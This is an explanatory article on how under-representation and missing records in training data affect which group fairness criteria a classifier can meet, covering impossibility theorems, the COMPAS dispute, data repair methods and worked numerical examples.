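# How under-representation in training data limits which fairness criteria a model can meet, and what data repair can recover

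## Representation bias, fairness criteria and data repair

A classifier is a rule that takes recorded facts about a case and returns a label. A bank's classifier might take an applicant's income and past debts and return "will repay" or "will not repay"; a hospital's might take a scan and return "disease" or "no disease". In machine learning, an algorithm learns the rule from training data, a table of past cases in which each record holds a person's features (such as income and debts) and label. The target population is the people to whom the bank or hospital then applies the rule, most of whom are not in the table.

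*Classification*, a chapter of the textbook on fair machine learning by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, follows the usual theory in treating a population as a probability distribution over features and labels, and training examples as independent draws from it. Representation bias arises when a group's records are too few, or are not a fair sample of the group, relative to the population the model will serve. This can happen because the assumption of independent draws fails for that group, but a group can also have too few records when the assumption holds. *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm throughout the Machine Learning Life Cycle* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) also includes the consequence in its definition, so that representation bias occurs only if the model generalizes badly for part of the population. It is clearer to define the bias separately from its consequence, since whether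 a shortage of records harms a group, and by which measure, is the question to be answered.

Langbridge, Quinn and Shorten (2024) point out in *Overcoming Representation Bias in Fairness-Aware Data Repair Using Optimal Transport* that under-represented groups are often ones that institutions have long turned away. Here, group A is the well-represented group and group B is the under-represented, disadvantaged one.

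### Three meanings of under-representation

People use "under-represented" for at least three different conditions, and a data set can have any one of them without the others.

One form of under-representation is a low share, where B makes up less of the training data than of the target population. The natural measure is the ratio of the two shares. *Medical Imaging AI Competitions Lack Fairness* (2025) divides each continent's share of the competition data by its share of the world's population, and a value below 1 means under-representation. *Fix Representation (Optimally) Before Fairness* (2026) gives the example of a health-risk model in which a minority supplies 10% of the training records but 30% of the people in the region served, a ratio of one third. The minority's records are still a representative sample of the minority, and only the proportions of the groups are wrong. A learning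 algorithm typically minimizes the average error over all records, so errors on the minority get a tenth of the weight when they should get three tenths. If a single simple rule has to serve both groups, it will be skewed towards the majority. If the model is flexible enough to fit a separate rule to each group, and there are plenty of records of both, the shares should hardly matter.

The data may also contain too few examples of B to learn from, whatever B's share. Suresh and Guttag imagine a medical data set of adults aged 18 to 40, of whom 5% are pregnant. Even with perfect sampling and a ratio of exactly 1, the model will likely be less reliable for pregnant patients because it has fewer examples of them. Shahbazi, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Representation Bias in Data*, add that random sampling doesn't solve this, since a group that is a small part of the population will also be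 a small part of the sample. A common response is to require a minimum number of records for every group, a standard called coverage. Coverage can conflict with matching the population's shares. *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems* (2022) contrasts a sample that is a "miniature" of the population with one that covers its variety, and notes that strictly pursuing coverage will usually make the sample's averages differ from the population's.

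How many records are enough? Langbridge and colleagues avoid a fixed minimum. In their definition a group suffers representation bias in a data set of size n if

p × n < n*

where p is the probability that a record belongs to the group and n* is the number of records it takes to learn the group's distribution. Suppose p is 0.05 and n* is 200. A data set of 1,000 should hold about 50 records of the group, which is too few; a data set of 4,000 should hold about 200, and the bias is gone although the group's share has not moved. They find n* by collecting records until one more barely changes the estimated distribution. Someone still has to decide what counts as "barely", so the method moves the arbitrary choice without quite removing it, but n* now depends on how complicated the group's data are.

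The remaining condition is skewed selection, where the records of B in the table are not typical of B. Suresh and Guttag give the example of an infectious disease for which hospitals have data only on people who seemed ill enough to send for screening. Shahbazi and colleagues describe a survey of teenage drug use that reaches high-school students but misses dropouts. Counting the records of B does not reveal this skew, which persists even if more records are collected from the same source.

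Two forms of skewed selection behave differently enough to need separate names. In label-dependent omission, records of B go missing at a rate that depends only on their true label. In omission through past decisions, earlier judgements about people determine who leaves a record. For example, a lender learns whether applicants repay only if it lends to them. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning* (Kilbertus, 2021) builds an approach on the fact that outcome labels often appear only after a particular decision. The lender's data lack the people whose features looked bad to the loan officer, so the omission depends on features and not on the label alone. Past decisions can also keep producing such gaps, because, as *Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (2026) observes, a decision-maker's actions often determine what data come in next.

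Collecting more data can reduce representation bias, which comes from missing records, but it doesn't correct wrong labels if the new labels come from the same source. Suresh and Guttag illustrate this with a medical researcher whose model misses more heart attacks in women than in men. She collects more records of women who had heart attacks, and the model improves. A colleague whose hiring model rates women poorly tries the same approach, but his model doesn't improve. His labels are scores that human raters gave to candidates, and more scores from the same raters repeat the same prejudice.

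### The fairness criteria

Group fairness criteria compare a classifier's results across groups. Write Y for a person's true label (1 for positive, 0 for negative), Ŷ for the label the classifier gives, and G for the person's group. The expression P(this | that) means the share of people with the property before the bar among those who meet the condition after it. For each group g there are three basic quantities:

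- base rate = P(Y = 1 | G = g), the share of the group whose true label is positive;
- true positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = g), the share of its actual positives that the classifier labels positive;
- false positive rate = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = g), the share of its actual negatives that the classifier labels positive.

"Positive" usually means the outcome people want, such as repaying a loan. Crime prediction reverses this usage. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017), for example, counts a defendant who reoffends as positive. The formulas stay the same, but a false positive then harms the defendant, who is wrongly predicted to reoffend.

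Demographic parity holds when the classifier labels the same share of each group positive:

P(Ŷ = 1 | G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | G = B)

Demographic parity does not use the true label. *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) counts this as an advantage, since reliable labels are often scarce. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, trace two flaws to it. First, a lender could satisfy demographic parity by approving applicants from groups A and B at the same rate, even if it chose well in A and badly in B. They note that this can happen unintentionally when one group has few or no training records, so a model that has learned almost nothing about B may still pass. Second, if the groups' base rates differ, demographic parity rules out even a perfect classifier.

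Their alternative brings the true label in. Equal opportunity holds when the true positive rate is the same in each group:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, G = B)

Equalized odds adds the same condition for the false positive rate:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

A perfect classifier always satisfies both criteria, but both depend on the recorded labels. If those labels already reflect an injustice, equalizing error rates measured against them does little good, though *Classification* argues that this objection applies to all supervised learning.

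The error rates start from what people are and ask how the classifier treats them. One can also start from what the classifier said and ask how often it was right. Predictive parity holds when, among people labelled positive, the same share is truly positive in each group:

P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1, G = B)

Many models give a score S between 0 and 1 before anyone turns it into a yes or a no. Calibration within groups, in the form that Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, use, holds when the score can be read as a probability in each group separately:

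P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s, for every score s and both groups

Calibration resembles predictive parity but does not guarantee it. Suppose a bank approves everyone who scores above 0.5, and the approved applicants all score 0.9 in group A and 0.6 in group B. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, 90% of the approved applicants in A will repay, but only 60% of those in B. Chouldechova notes that calibration does guarantee predictive parity when the score has only two values. Calibration also takes the least effort to achieve of the fairness criteria. According to *Classification*, ordinary training with no fairness constraint tends to produce it, at least approximately, provided the model can tell the groups apart.

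Each of these criteria concerns how group, true label and classifier output occur together in some set of people. A classifier may therefore meet a criterion on one population or data set and fail it on another.

### A worked example

Suppose a target population of 10,000 people has 8,000 in group A and 2,000 in group B, with a base rate of 1/2 in both groups. A classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. How it was trained does not matter yet. These rates give the following counts.

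| On the whole population | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Actual positives | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual negatives | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| Actual positives labelled positive | 3,200 | 800 |
| Actual negatives labelled positive | 800 | 200 |
| Share of the group labelled positive | 4,000 / 8,000 = 0.5 | 1,000 / 2,000 = 0.5 |
| True positive rate | 3,200 / 4,000 = 0.8 | 800 / 1,000 = 0.8 |
| False positive rate | 800 / 4,000 = 0.2 | 200 / 1,000 = 0.2 |
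| Truly positive among those labelled positive | 3,200 / 4,000 = 0.8 | 800 / 1,000 = 0.8 |
| Truly positive among those labelled negative | 800 / 4,000 = 0.2 | 200 / 1,000 = 0.2 |

Demographic parity holds because the classifier labels half of each group positive. Equal opportunity and equalized odds hold by construction. Predictive parity holds because precision is 0.8 in both groups. Calibration holds if everyone labelled positive gets a score of 0.8 and everyone labelled negative gets 0.2, since the last two rows show that both scores are accurate in both groups. These criteria can all hold together because the base rates are equal. Kleinberg and colleagues proved that when base rates differ, calibration and balanced errors can coexist only if prediction is perfect.

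The training data include all 8,000 people in group A and all 1,000 of B's negatives, but only 500 of B's 1,000 positives. This pattern comes from Blum and Stangl (2019), who in *Recovering from Biased Data* discard each positive record of the disadvantaged group with a fixed probability, here one half, and keep every other record. They suggest that qualified people from B might be missing for cultural reasons or because they had other options.

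B's share of the records is only mildly low, at 1,500 of 9,500, or 15.8%, against 20% of the population, a ratio of 0.79. Those 1,500 records may be ample for a model with a handful of features and too few for one with thousands. The main problem is which records are missing. Half of B's positives have been omitted, so the table now has two negatives in B for every positive. The omission is purely label-dependent, because the 500 remaining positives are a fair sample of the original 1,000.

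### Data repair

Data repair means changing the training data before a model is trained, to make the model fairer. Surveys classify it as "pre-processing", and their lists of methods overlap but differ. Reweighting makes some records count for more than others in training. Resampling duplicates or drops records, which has a similar effect and suits learning algorithms that cannot take weights. Adding records means collecting new ones or generating artificial ones. Transforming features changes the recorded values so that the groups look alike. This can be done with a learned representation that hides group membership, or with optimal transport, which moves one distribution onto another with the least total movement. Langbridge and colleagues, for instance, move both groups to a distribution halfway between them. Many lists, such as that of Shahbazi and colleagues, also include relabelling,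 which changes the labels of selected records and so addresses wrong labels more than missing people.

Data repair is popular, according to Langbridge and colleagues, because any model can be used after it. Some repairs also come with a provable fairness guarantee for any model. If the repaired features carry no information about group membership, neither does anything a model computes from them, so every classifier that uses only those features satisfies demographic parity on the repaired distribution. *Certifying and removing disparate impact* (2014), an early work on repair, offers a guarantee of this sort for all classifiers. The alternatives are more restrictive. Building a fairness constraint into the learning algorithm can give better accuracy, but it requires access to the training process and usually suits only certain kinds of model. Adjusting a finished model's outputs works on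 any model, but it openly treats the groups differently.

The theorem covers only demographic parity, not equal opportunity, equalized odds or predictive parity, which all involve the true label. *Fair Data Pre-Processing with Imperfect Attribute Space* (2026) lists many repair methods that aim at demographic parity. Langbridge and colleagues also warn that representation bias can inherently limit the fairness a model can attain, even after repair. Which criteria can a model still meet after data repair, and on whom should we measure them?

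Whether a model meets a fairness criterion can depend on the data used to check it, which may be the repaired data, the original data, records held back from the same source, or the target population. Records held back from a skewed source have the same skew. Blum and Stangl check their fairness constraints on the biased data, because a learner has nothing else, but judge success by whether the learner recovers the best classifier for the true distribution. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, delete records of the disadvantaged group from the training data but keep them in the test data, so that they can measure fairness on a set their deletions did not touch. They can do this because they created the gap themselves, whereas a bank that has 1,500 records of group B and is missing another 500 cannot test on the missing records, and may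 not know that they are missing.

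## Why unequal base rates make fairness criteria incompatible

In 2016, a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants in US courts on their risk of reoffending, drew wide attention to conflicts between fairness criteria. The news organization ProPublica found that among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have been labeled high-risk. Northpointe, the tool's developer, answered that a high-risk label was equally reliable in both groups, a criterion called predictive parity. Both findings were correct, which was possible because recorded reoffending was more common among the Black defendants. *The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces such conflicts to the 1960s and 1970s, when researchers proposed several definitions of a fair educational or employment test and then showed that the definitions could not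 all hold at once.

### Precision and error rates

Take a group of N people with base rate p. A classifier with true positive rate TPR and false positive rate FPR correctly labels TPR × p × N people positive, and wrongly labels FPR × (1 − p) × N people positive. Its positive predictive value (PPV), or precision, is the share of its positive labels that are right. The ratio of wrong positive labels to right ones is therefore

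(1 − PPV)/PPV = FPR × (1 − p) / (TPR × p)

N has cancelled. Rearranging gives the identity on which Chouldechova bases her result:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

Suppose the base rate is 1/2 in group A and 1/3 in group B, and the classifier has a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in both. The false positive rates then follow:

- group A: 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2
- group B: 0.5 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.1

Suppose a classifier has a true positive rate of 80% and a precision of 80% in both groups. If group B has 500 positives and 1,000 negatives, the classifier finds 400 of the positives. Those 400 make up 80% of its positive labels, so it must also label 100 negatives as positive, a false positive rate of 10%. If group A has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, the classifier finds 800 positives and mislabels 200 negatives, a false positive rate of 20%. Better training can change the precision or the true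 positive rate, but while both stay equal across the groups, the false positive rates must differ unless the classifier makes no false positives.

There is one exception besides equal base rates. If PPV is 1, the right-hand side is zero at every base rate, so a classifier that never wrongly labels anyone positive can satisfy predictive parity and equalized odds together, even if it misses many actual positives.

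Chouldechova analysed COMPAS data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Within two years, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended. The factor p/(1 − p), where p is the reoffending rate, is therefore 1.04 for Black defendants and 0.64 for white defendants. If precision and true positive rates were equal across the two groups, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Their true positive rate was also higher, which widened the gap in false positive rates.

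Keeping precision equal while lowering the Black defendants' false positive rate to that of white defendants would mean missing about 70% of the Black defendants who reoffend. Chouldechova thinks it may be better in some cases to give up equal precision (predictive parity), for instance by using a different cutoff for each group. She also warns that the data record only the reoffending that the authorities detected. In the statistics she quotes, US police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes. If they catch offenders in one group more often, the base rates in the formula are wrong, and so is the gap in error rates that they seem to force.

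### Calibration and average scores

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a similar result for scores. Their criteria are calibration within groups and two balance conditions, which require that actual positives have the same average score in each group and that actual negatives do too. The balance conditions extend equal error rates to scores that can take values other than 0 and 1.

The proof needs only averages. Adding up the calibrated scores of a whole group gives its number of positives, so the group's average score must equal its base rate p. Write m₁ for the average score of its actual positives and m₀ for that of its actual negatives. Then

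p × m₁ + (1 − p) × m₀ = p

and so

m₀ = p/(1 − p) × (1 − m₁)

Balance requires m₀ and m₁ to be the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, p/(1 − p) differs too, and the equation can hold for both groups only if m₁ = 1. Every actual positive then has a score of 1 and every actual negative a score of 0, which is perfect prediction. For example, if the base rates are 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B and positives average 0.8 in both groups, negatives must average 0.2 in A and 0.1 in B, which violates balance.

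Perfect prediction requires that everyone with the same recorded features have the same true label, which is hardly ever true for loans or crime. Collecting more records without adding new features would not change this.

Equal base rates make the three conditions compatible, but they don't guarantee a useful score. Giving everyone the common base rate as a score always satisfies all three conditions, but it distinguishes nobody. If B's features carry no information about the label, every calibrated score gives each member of B the base rate, and balance then requires the same score for everyone in A, however informative A's features are. Equal base rates also don't ensure that a model meets every other fairness criterion. Matsui Smola and Smola prove that whenever the groups' feature distributions differ, a model can pass any finite list of criteria that compare those distributions and still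 fail a further one.

### Which pairs conflict

Demographic parity also conflicts with the other criteria. A score satisfies demographic parity if it has the same distribution in both groups, and equalized odds if it has the same distribution in both groups among actual positives and also among actual negatives. The table lists the exceptions that remain when base rates differ. Three of its rows follow from a theorem of Matsui Smola and Smola, and the row on predictive parity follows from the identity above.

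| Criteria, when base rates differ | What can still meet both |
|---|---|
| Demographic parity and equalized odds | Only labels or scores unrelated to the truth |
| Equalized odds and predictive parity | Only a classifier with no false positives, or a useless one with no true positives |
| Equalized odds and calibration within groups | Only perfect prediction |
| Demographic parity and calibration within groups | Nothing |

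A line of algebra explains the conflict between demographic parity and equalized odds. The share of a group that a classifier labels positive is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If both groups have the same TPR and FPR, their shares differ by

(p_A − p_B) × (TPR − FPR)

With a TPR of 0.8 and an FPR of 0.2 in both groups, the classifier labels 50% of A and 40% of B positive. The difference disappears only if TPR equals FPR, which means actual positives are no more likely than actual negatives to be labeled positive. Even a perfect classifier labels different shares of the two groups positive, because those shares equal the base rates. Demographic parity and calibration are always incompatible when base rates differ, because calibrated scores must average p_A in group A and p_B in group B.

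Weaker combinations of criteria can still be met when base rates differ. The example with a PPV and a TPR of 0.8 in both groups meets predictive parity and equal opportunity. Demographic parity and predictive parity can also hold together. If a classifier labels 30% of each group positive with a precision of 0.8, it meets both, but it finds 48% of the actual positives in A and 72% of those in B, so it falls far short of equal opportunity.

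### The price of demographic parity

Demographic parity has a minimum cost in errors when base rates differ, and the proof is short. In any group, the share labelled positive minus the share truly positive equals the share of false positives minus the share of false negatives, both counted as fractions of the whole group. The error rate is the sum of those two fractions, so it is at least as large as their difference. If s is the share that the classifier labels positive in both groups, then

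error in A ≥ |s − p_A| and error in B ≥ |s − p_B|

Adding the two gives

error in A + error in B ≥ |p_A − p_B|

If a classifier must label the same share of each group positive, and the base rates are 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B, the two groups' error rates must add up to at least 1/6, even if the classifier has perfect information about everyone. For example, it could label exactly the right half of A positive and make no errors there. It would then have to label 750 of the 1,500 people in B positive when only 500 are, which is 250 errors, or 1/6 of the group.

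The bound does not depend on the sizes of the groups, but group size does affect where the errors fall. Suppose A is 80% of the population and a designer with perfect information wants the fewest errors overall. Moving s one point away from A's base rate causes four times as many errors as moving it one point away from B's. The designer should therefore set s at A's base rate, which puts every error in B. Dividing the errors differently would increase the total.

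### Ways round the theorems

One response is to keep calibration and give up only one of the balance conditions. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, show when this works. They use the average score of actual negatives as a generalized false positive rate, and the average of 1 minus the score among actual positives as a generalized false negative rate. For any calibrated score the two are in a fixed proportion:

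false negative rate = (1 − p)/p × false positive rate

On a graph of one error rate against the other, each group has its own straight line through the origin. The lines of two groups with different base rates meet only at the origin, which represents perfect prediction, so both rates can be equal across the groups only if prediction is perfect. Equalizing one rate, or one weighted sum of the two, is often possible because the groups can be at different points on their lines.

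To equalize an error rate between two groups while keeping scores calibrated, the designer picks random members of the group with the lower error and replaces their scores with that group's base rate. For example, suppose a calibrated score has a generalized false positive rate of 0.2 in group A and 0.1 in group B, and a false negative rate of 0.2 in both. To raise B's false positive rate to 0.2, the designer must replace the scores of 3/7 of group B, about 43%, with B's base rate of 1/3. B's false negative rate then doubles to 0.4, while A's error rates stay the same. Pleiss and colleagues prove that if the original scores cannot be improved, no other calibrated solution has lower error, and they find the result hard to defend in health care or criminal justice.

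Even one error-rate constraint can be impossible to meet, because the worse-served group's error must not exceed what the other group's error would be if everyone in that other group were scored at its base rate. The COMPAS data did not meet this condition, because matching the generalized false positive rates would have required scores for white defendants that were less accurate than scores using no individual information. On US census income data, Pleiss and colleagues could equalize the false negative rates of men and women, but the gap in false positive rates grew. For cases like COMPAS, they recommend improving predictions for the worse-served group with more data or better features.

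In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Reich and Vijaykumar (2021) instead require the score to be calibrated and the yes-or-no labels to have equal error rates across groups, where a decision-maker produces the labels by applying one cutoff to everyone. Because the score and the labels are separate outputs, the theorem about a single score does not rule out meeting both requirements.

Their construction starts from a classifier's labels. Suppose the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups, and the base rates are 1/2 in group A and 1/3 in group B. Of the people labelled positive, 80% in group A and 67% in group B are truly positive. Of those labelled negative, 20% in group A and 11% in group B are truly positive. Each person's score is the percentage for their group and label. The scores are calibrated by construction, and a common cutoff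 of 0.5 recovers the original labels, with equal error rates.

The balance conditions still fail, as they must. Actual positives have an average score of 0.68 in A and 0.56 in B. Predictive parity also fails, since a positive label is correct 80% of the time in A and 67% of the time in B. Whether this difference matters depends on who uses the label and whether they also see the score.

The method works only if, in each group, the cutoff is above the share of people labelled negative who are actually positive, and no higher than the share of people labelled positive who are actually positive. In this example, a lender with a cutoff of 0.7 would reject everyone in B, because the highest score there is 0.67. More informative features can widen the range of cutoffs that work. Reich and Vijaykumar removed the racial gap in COMPAS error rates at a cutoff of 0.54 while keeping the scores calibrated.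 Pleiss and colleagues could not equalize even one rate on COMPAS scores, but they were trying to match average scores rather than labels.

Reich and Vijaykumar also simulated a lender using survey data with more than 1,800 features, and required only equal true positive rates between more and less educated applicants. The most accurate scores approved 79.5% of creditworthy applicants in the more educated group and 66.1% in the other. Their method approved 72.7% in both and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532 on their scale. Leaving out sensitive features, a common attempt at fairness, did worse than their method on every count, approving 60.3% and 51.8% with a loss of 0.591.

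### How much a tolerance helps

The theorems so far concern exact equality, which nobody expects in practice. Kleinberg and colleagues proved an approximate version. If their three conditions hold to within a factor of 1 ± ε, then either the base rates differ by at most f(ε) or actual positives have an average score of at least 1 − f(ε) in both groups, where

f(ε) = √ε × max(1, 3√ε + 3/4)

At a tolerance of 1%, f is about 0.105. The 12-point base-rate gap in the COMPAS data is larger than that, so only near-perfect prediction could satisfy the criteria. At 5%, f is about 0.32, so the theorem rules out nothing at a 12-point gap. The approximate theorem is strict for small tolerances but rules out little at the tolerances practitioners often accept.

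Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, explore that looser range. For false positive rates, false negative rates and accuracy, each allowed to differ by up to γ between groups, they derive the fraction of all combinations of the two error rates that remain feasible at a base-rate gap of d:

4γ/d − 4γ²/d²

With γ = 0.05 and base rates of 0.3 and 0.5, the fraction is 0.75. Accuracy is easier to equalize than precision because a classifier whose false positive rate equals its false negative rate has the same accuracy at any base rate. Two groups can therefore have exactly the same false positive rate, false negative rate and accuracy without perfect prediction.

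Bell and colleagues found no such formula for precision and counted solutions by computer, in steps of 0.01. Over all pairs of base rates, the count rose from 3,640 with no tolerance to 199,314 with a tolerance of 0.1. These totals depend on the step size, so only the comparison between them is very informative. At a tolerance of 0.05, there were many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 percentage points.

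In the running example, a tolerance of five percentage points is enough for a classifier to meet all three criteria. With base rates of 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B, a classifier could have precision of 0.82 in A and 0.77 in B, and true positive rates of 0.80 and 0.85. The identity then gives false positive rates of 0.176 and 0.127. But A's negatives are 38% more likely than B's to be labeled positive, so the same classifier could fail a standard based on ratios.

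On real data, Bell and colleagues allowed the ratios between groups in false positive rate, false negative rate and precision to range from 0.8 to 1.2. They tested 32 combinations of an outcome and a sensitive attribute from five data sets. For each, they checked whether some selection of k people would keep all three ratios in that range without lowering overall precision. At least one k worked for 29 of the 32 combinations.

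That result establishes only that a suitable selection exists, because the program that chose the people knew their true labels. A model trained on features may never find such a selection, and Bell and colleagues leave open how to find models that do. The ratio of false negative rates is also a lenient test when few people are selected. In a diabetes data set with base rates of 90% for women and 45% for men, selections of 5% to 10% of patients passed. With base rates this far apart, the identity and the permitted ratios limit the women's true positive rate to roughly a third of the men's. A selection that included 20% of the men at risk and 4% of the women at risk would still pass on false negatives, because the false negative rates of 80% and 96% have a ratio of 1.2. It would fail equal opportunity, which compares true positive rates, by a wide margin.

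Small gaps in base rates are thus a weaker obstacle than the exact theorems suggest. Large gaps remain a serious obstacle, particularly for rare outcomes. On a German-language test in Ukraine, where base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban students, no selection of any size met the ratios.

### Group size and the theorem

The conclusion of Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem depends on the groups' base rates and on whether the features allow perfect prediction. The number of people in each group appears in the proof only as the denominator of the base rate. If group B had 150 or 15,000 people instead of 1,500, and a third of them were still positive, the conclusion would be the same. The theorem therefore does not establish that representation bias can inherently limit fairness, though Langbridge and colleagues cite it to support that warning.

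Representation bias, in Langbridge and colleagues' sense of having too few records to learn a group's distribution, therefore neither causes the conflict nor is needed for it. If a data set has 8,000 records of A and 50 of B, with a base rate of 1/2 in each, it has far too few records of B, but the theorem does not rule out meeting all three conditions. The theorem does rule this out for a data set with a million records of each group and base rates of 1/2 and 1/3, even though neither group is short of records.

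Kleinberg and colleagues also assume that the decision-maker knows the true share of positives among people with each combination of features, which is hard to estimate from too few records. They point out that this assumption makes their result stronger, since not knowing those shares can only make matters worse. But the theorem doesn't show how much worse a shortage of records makes them.

Just before the citation, Langbridge and colleagues observe that non-white people in a census income data set have less education on average, which is associated with lower predicted salaries. This difference in features and outcomes between groups could persist no matter how many records anyone collected. Disadvantaged groups often have both few records and a lower recorded rate of good outcomes, so it is easy to mistake the effects of one for those of the other.

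Unequal base rates in the target population inherently limit which fairness criteria a model can meet, because changing the training data does not change the population. Collecting more records removes only the limits caused by a shortage of data.

The claim can still be true in particular cases, but it needs a further step to connect missing records to the theorem, possibly through base rates or prediction error. The theorem applies to any collection of people and labels, so its result can differ between a training table and the population. If positives are more likely than negatives to be missing from B, the table can show a base-rate gap that the population does not have. Too few examples of B can also make predictions for B worse. Pleiss and colleagues, and Reich and Vijaykumar, show that poor predictions shrink the set of compromises available.

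## How missing records change base rates and fairness measurements

Missing records can create a base-rate gap in the training table that does not exist in the population, making compatible fairness criteria appear to conflict. They can also hide a real gap and the conflict it causes.

Comparing one fixed classifier's results on the population with its results on the recorded data isolates the effect of missing records. If A's records are complete and there is enough data to rule out chance differences, how the results differ depends on why B's records are missing.

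### Omission by group alone

If every record of B has the same chance of going missing, the remaining records are a representative sample of B. In the running example, B has 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, and the classifier has a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2. Dropping half of B at random leaves 500 of each. The classifier labels 400 of the remaining positives and 100 of the remaining negatives as positive, so it still selects half the group with a precision of 0.8. None of the within-group rates that the fairness criteria compare has changed. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) reports simulations in which randomly undersampling one group likewise had no effect on the fairness metrics, except in degenerate cases.

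Losing records at random from one group can change figures pooled over both groups. If a classifier is 90% accurate in group A and 70% accurate in group B, and B is a fifth of the population, its overall accuracy is 86%. Losing half of B's records at random raises the measured figure to about 88%, although the gap between the groups is still 20 points.

### Omission by group and label

Now suppose that B's true base rate is p, that each positive record of B stays in the table with probability b, and that every negative record stays. For every N people in B, the table holds bpN positives and (1 − p)N negatives, so the observed base rate is

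bp / (bp + 1 − p)

With p = 1/2 and b = 1/2, this is 0.25/0.75, or 1/3.

The rule is simpler in terms of odds, the number of positives per negative. Omission multiplies B's odds by b, here lowering them from 1 to 1/2. *How to be fair?* (Favier, Calders and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version in which negatives can go missing too. Omission then multiplies the odds by the share of positives that stay divided by the share of negatives that stay. Omission affects the base rate only through this ratio, so keeping 40% of the positives and 80% of the negatives has the same effect as keeping half the positives and all the negatives.

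The true positive rate does not change. Positives go missing regardless of their features, so the table loses the positives the classifier finds at the same rate as those it misses, and b cancels from the fraction. The same reasoning applies to negatives and the false positive rate. Equal opportunity and equalized odds therefore hold on the data exactly when they hold in the population. Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove this in *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* for any change in base rates that leaves the features of each group's positives and negatives distributed as before. They have in mind changes over time, such as a disease becoming more common in one group, but the same algebra applies to missing records.

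Demographic parity and predictive parity depend on the mix of positives and negatives, so the observed base rate p′ takes the place of p in both. Precision, for example, becomes

p′ × TPR / (p′ × TPR + (1 − p′) × FPR)

where the denominator is the share labelled positive.

In the running example, the training data hold 500 positives and 1,000 negatives from B. The classifier labels 400 of the positives and 200 of the negatives as positive. It therefore labels 600/1,500, or 0.4, of B as positive, compared with 0.5 in the population. Its precision for B is 400/600, or 0.67, compared with 0.8 in the population. The figures for A are still 0.5 and 0.8. Calibration also appears to fail for B, because in these data 67% of the people with a score of 0.8 are positive, as are 11% of those with a score of 0.2.

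The classifier meets equalized odds, demographic parity, predictive parity and calibration in the population, but it meets only equalized odds in these data. The missing records cause the entire conflict. The theorems would seem to explain it to an analyst who has only these data, since the observed base rates are 1/2 in A and 1/3 in B. A better model would not remove the conflict. Blum and Stangl point out that even a perfect classifier fails demographic parity on such data, because it labels half of A and a third of B positive.

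When only B's base rate has changed, a classifier can satisfy demographic parity on both the data and the population only if its predictions carry no information about who in B is positive. Asiaee and Aryan show that when both groups have lost records, a classifier can also satisfy it on both if the two shifts change the groups' selection rates by the same amount. In their simulations, the gap in equalized odds stayed at about 0.03 however far they shifted the base rates, while the gap in demographic parity grew from near zero to over 0.2.

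When positives are rare, missing records can change precision much more than the selection rate. Suppose the true base rate is 10% and the classifier's true and false positive rates stay at 0.8 and 0.2. If half the positive records are missing, the measured selection rate falls from 26% to 23%, while precision falls from 31% to 18%.

Correcting a gap in selection rates that exists only in the training data can create one in the population. Suppose a designer randomly selects one in six of the people in B whom the classifier labels negative and relabels them positive. On the training data, this raises B's selection rate to 0.5, matching A's. In the population, it raises B's rate to 0.58 and breaks the demographic parity that held before. Favier and colleagues use a general result of this kind to explain an earlier experiment on data with missing records. Models trained for demographic parity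 on those data overshot it, while a model trained with parity measured on unbiased, unlabelled data did not.

### Omission by features

Records can also go missing at a rate that depends on people's features, as when a lender learns about repayment only from the applicants it approved. Suppose the omission depends on the same features the classifier uses, and half the people in B whom the classifier would label negative have no record. The table then lacks 100 positives and 400 negatives, leaving 900 positives and 600 negatives, and B's base rate appears to be 0.6. The measured true positive rate is 800/900, or 0.89, and the false positive rate is 200/600, or 0.33. The classifier labels two thirds of B's records positive, compared with half of A's. It appears to violate both equalized odds and demographic parity, although it meets both in the population.

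Precision is still 0.8, because no one whom the classifier labels positive is missing. More generally, omission by features does not change the share of positives among people with any given features. Goel, Amayuelas and colleagues (2020) show in *The Importance of Modeling Data Missingness in Algorithmic Fairness* that this share can be estimated from the incomplete data but the distribution of the features cannot. Error rates and selection rates depend on that distribution, so measuring them directly on the data gives the wrong answer however many records there are. The share of positives can be recovered only where some records exist. A lender that refused everyone below a certain income cannot recover it for those people, because it has no repayment records for them.

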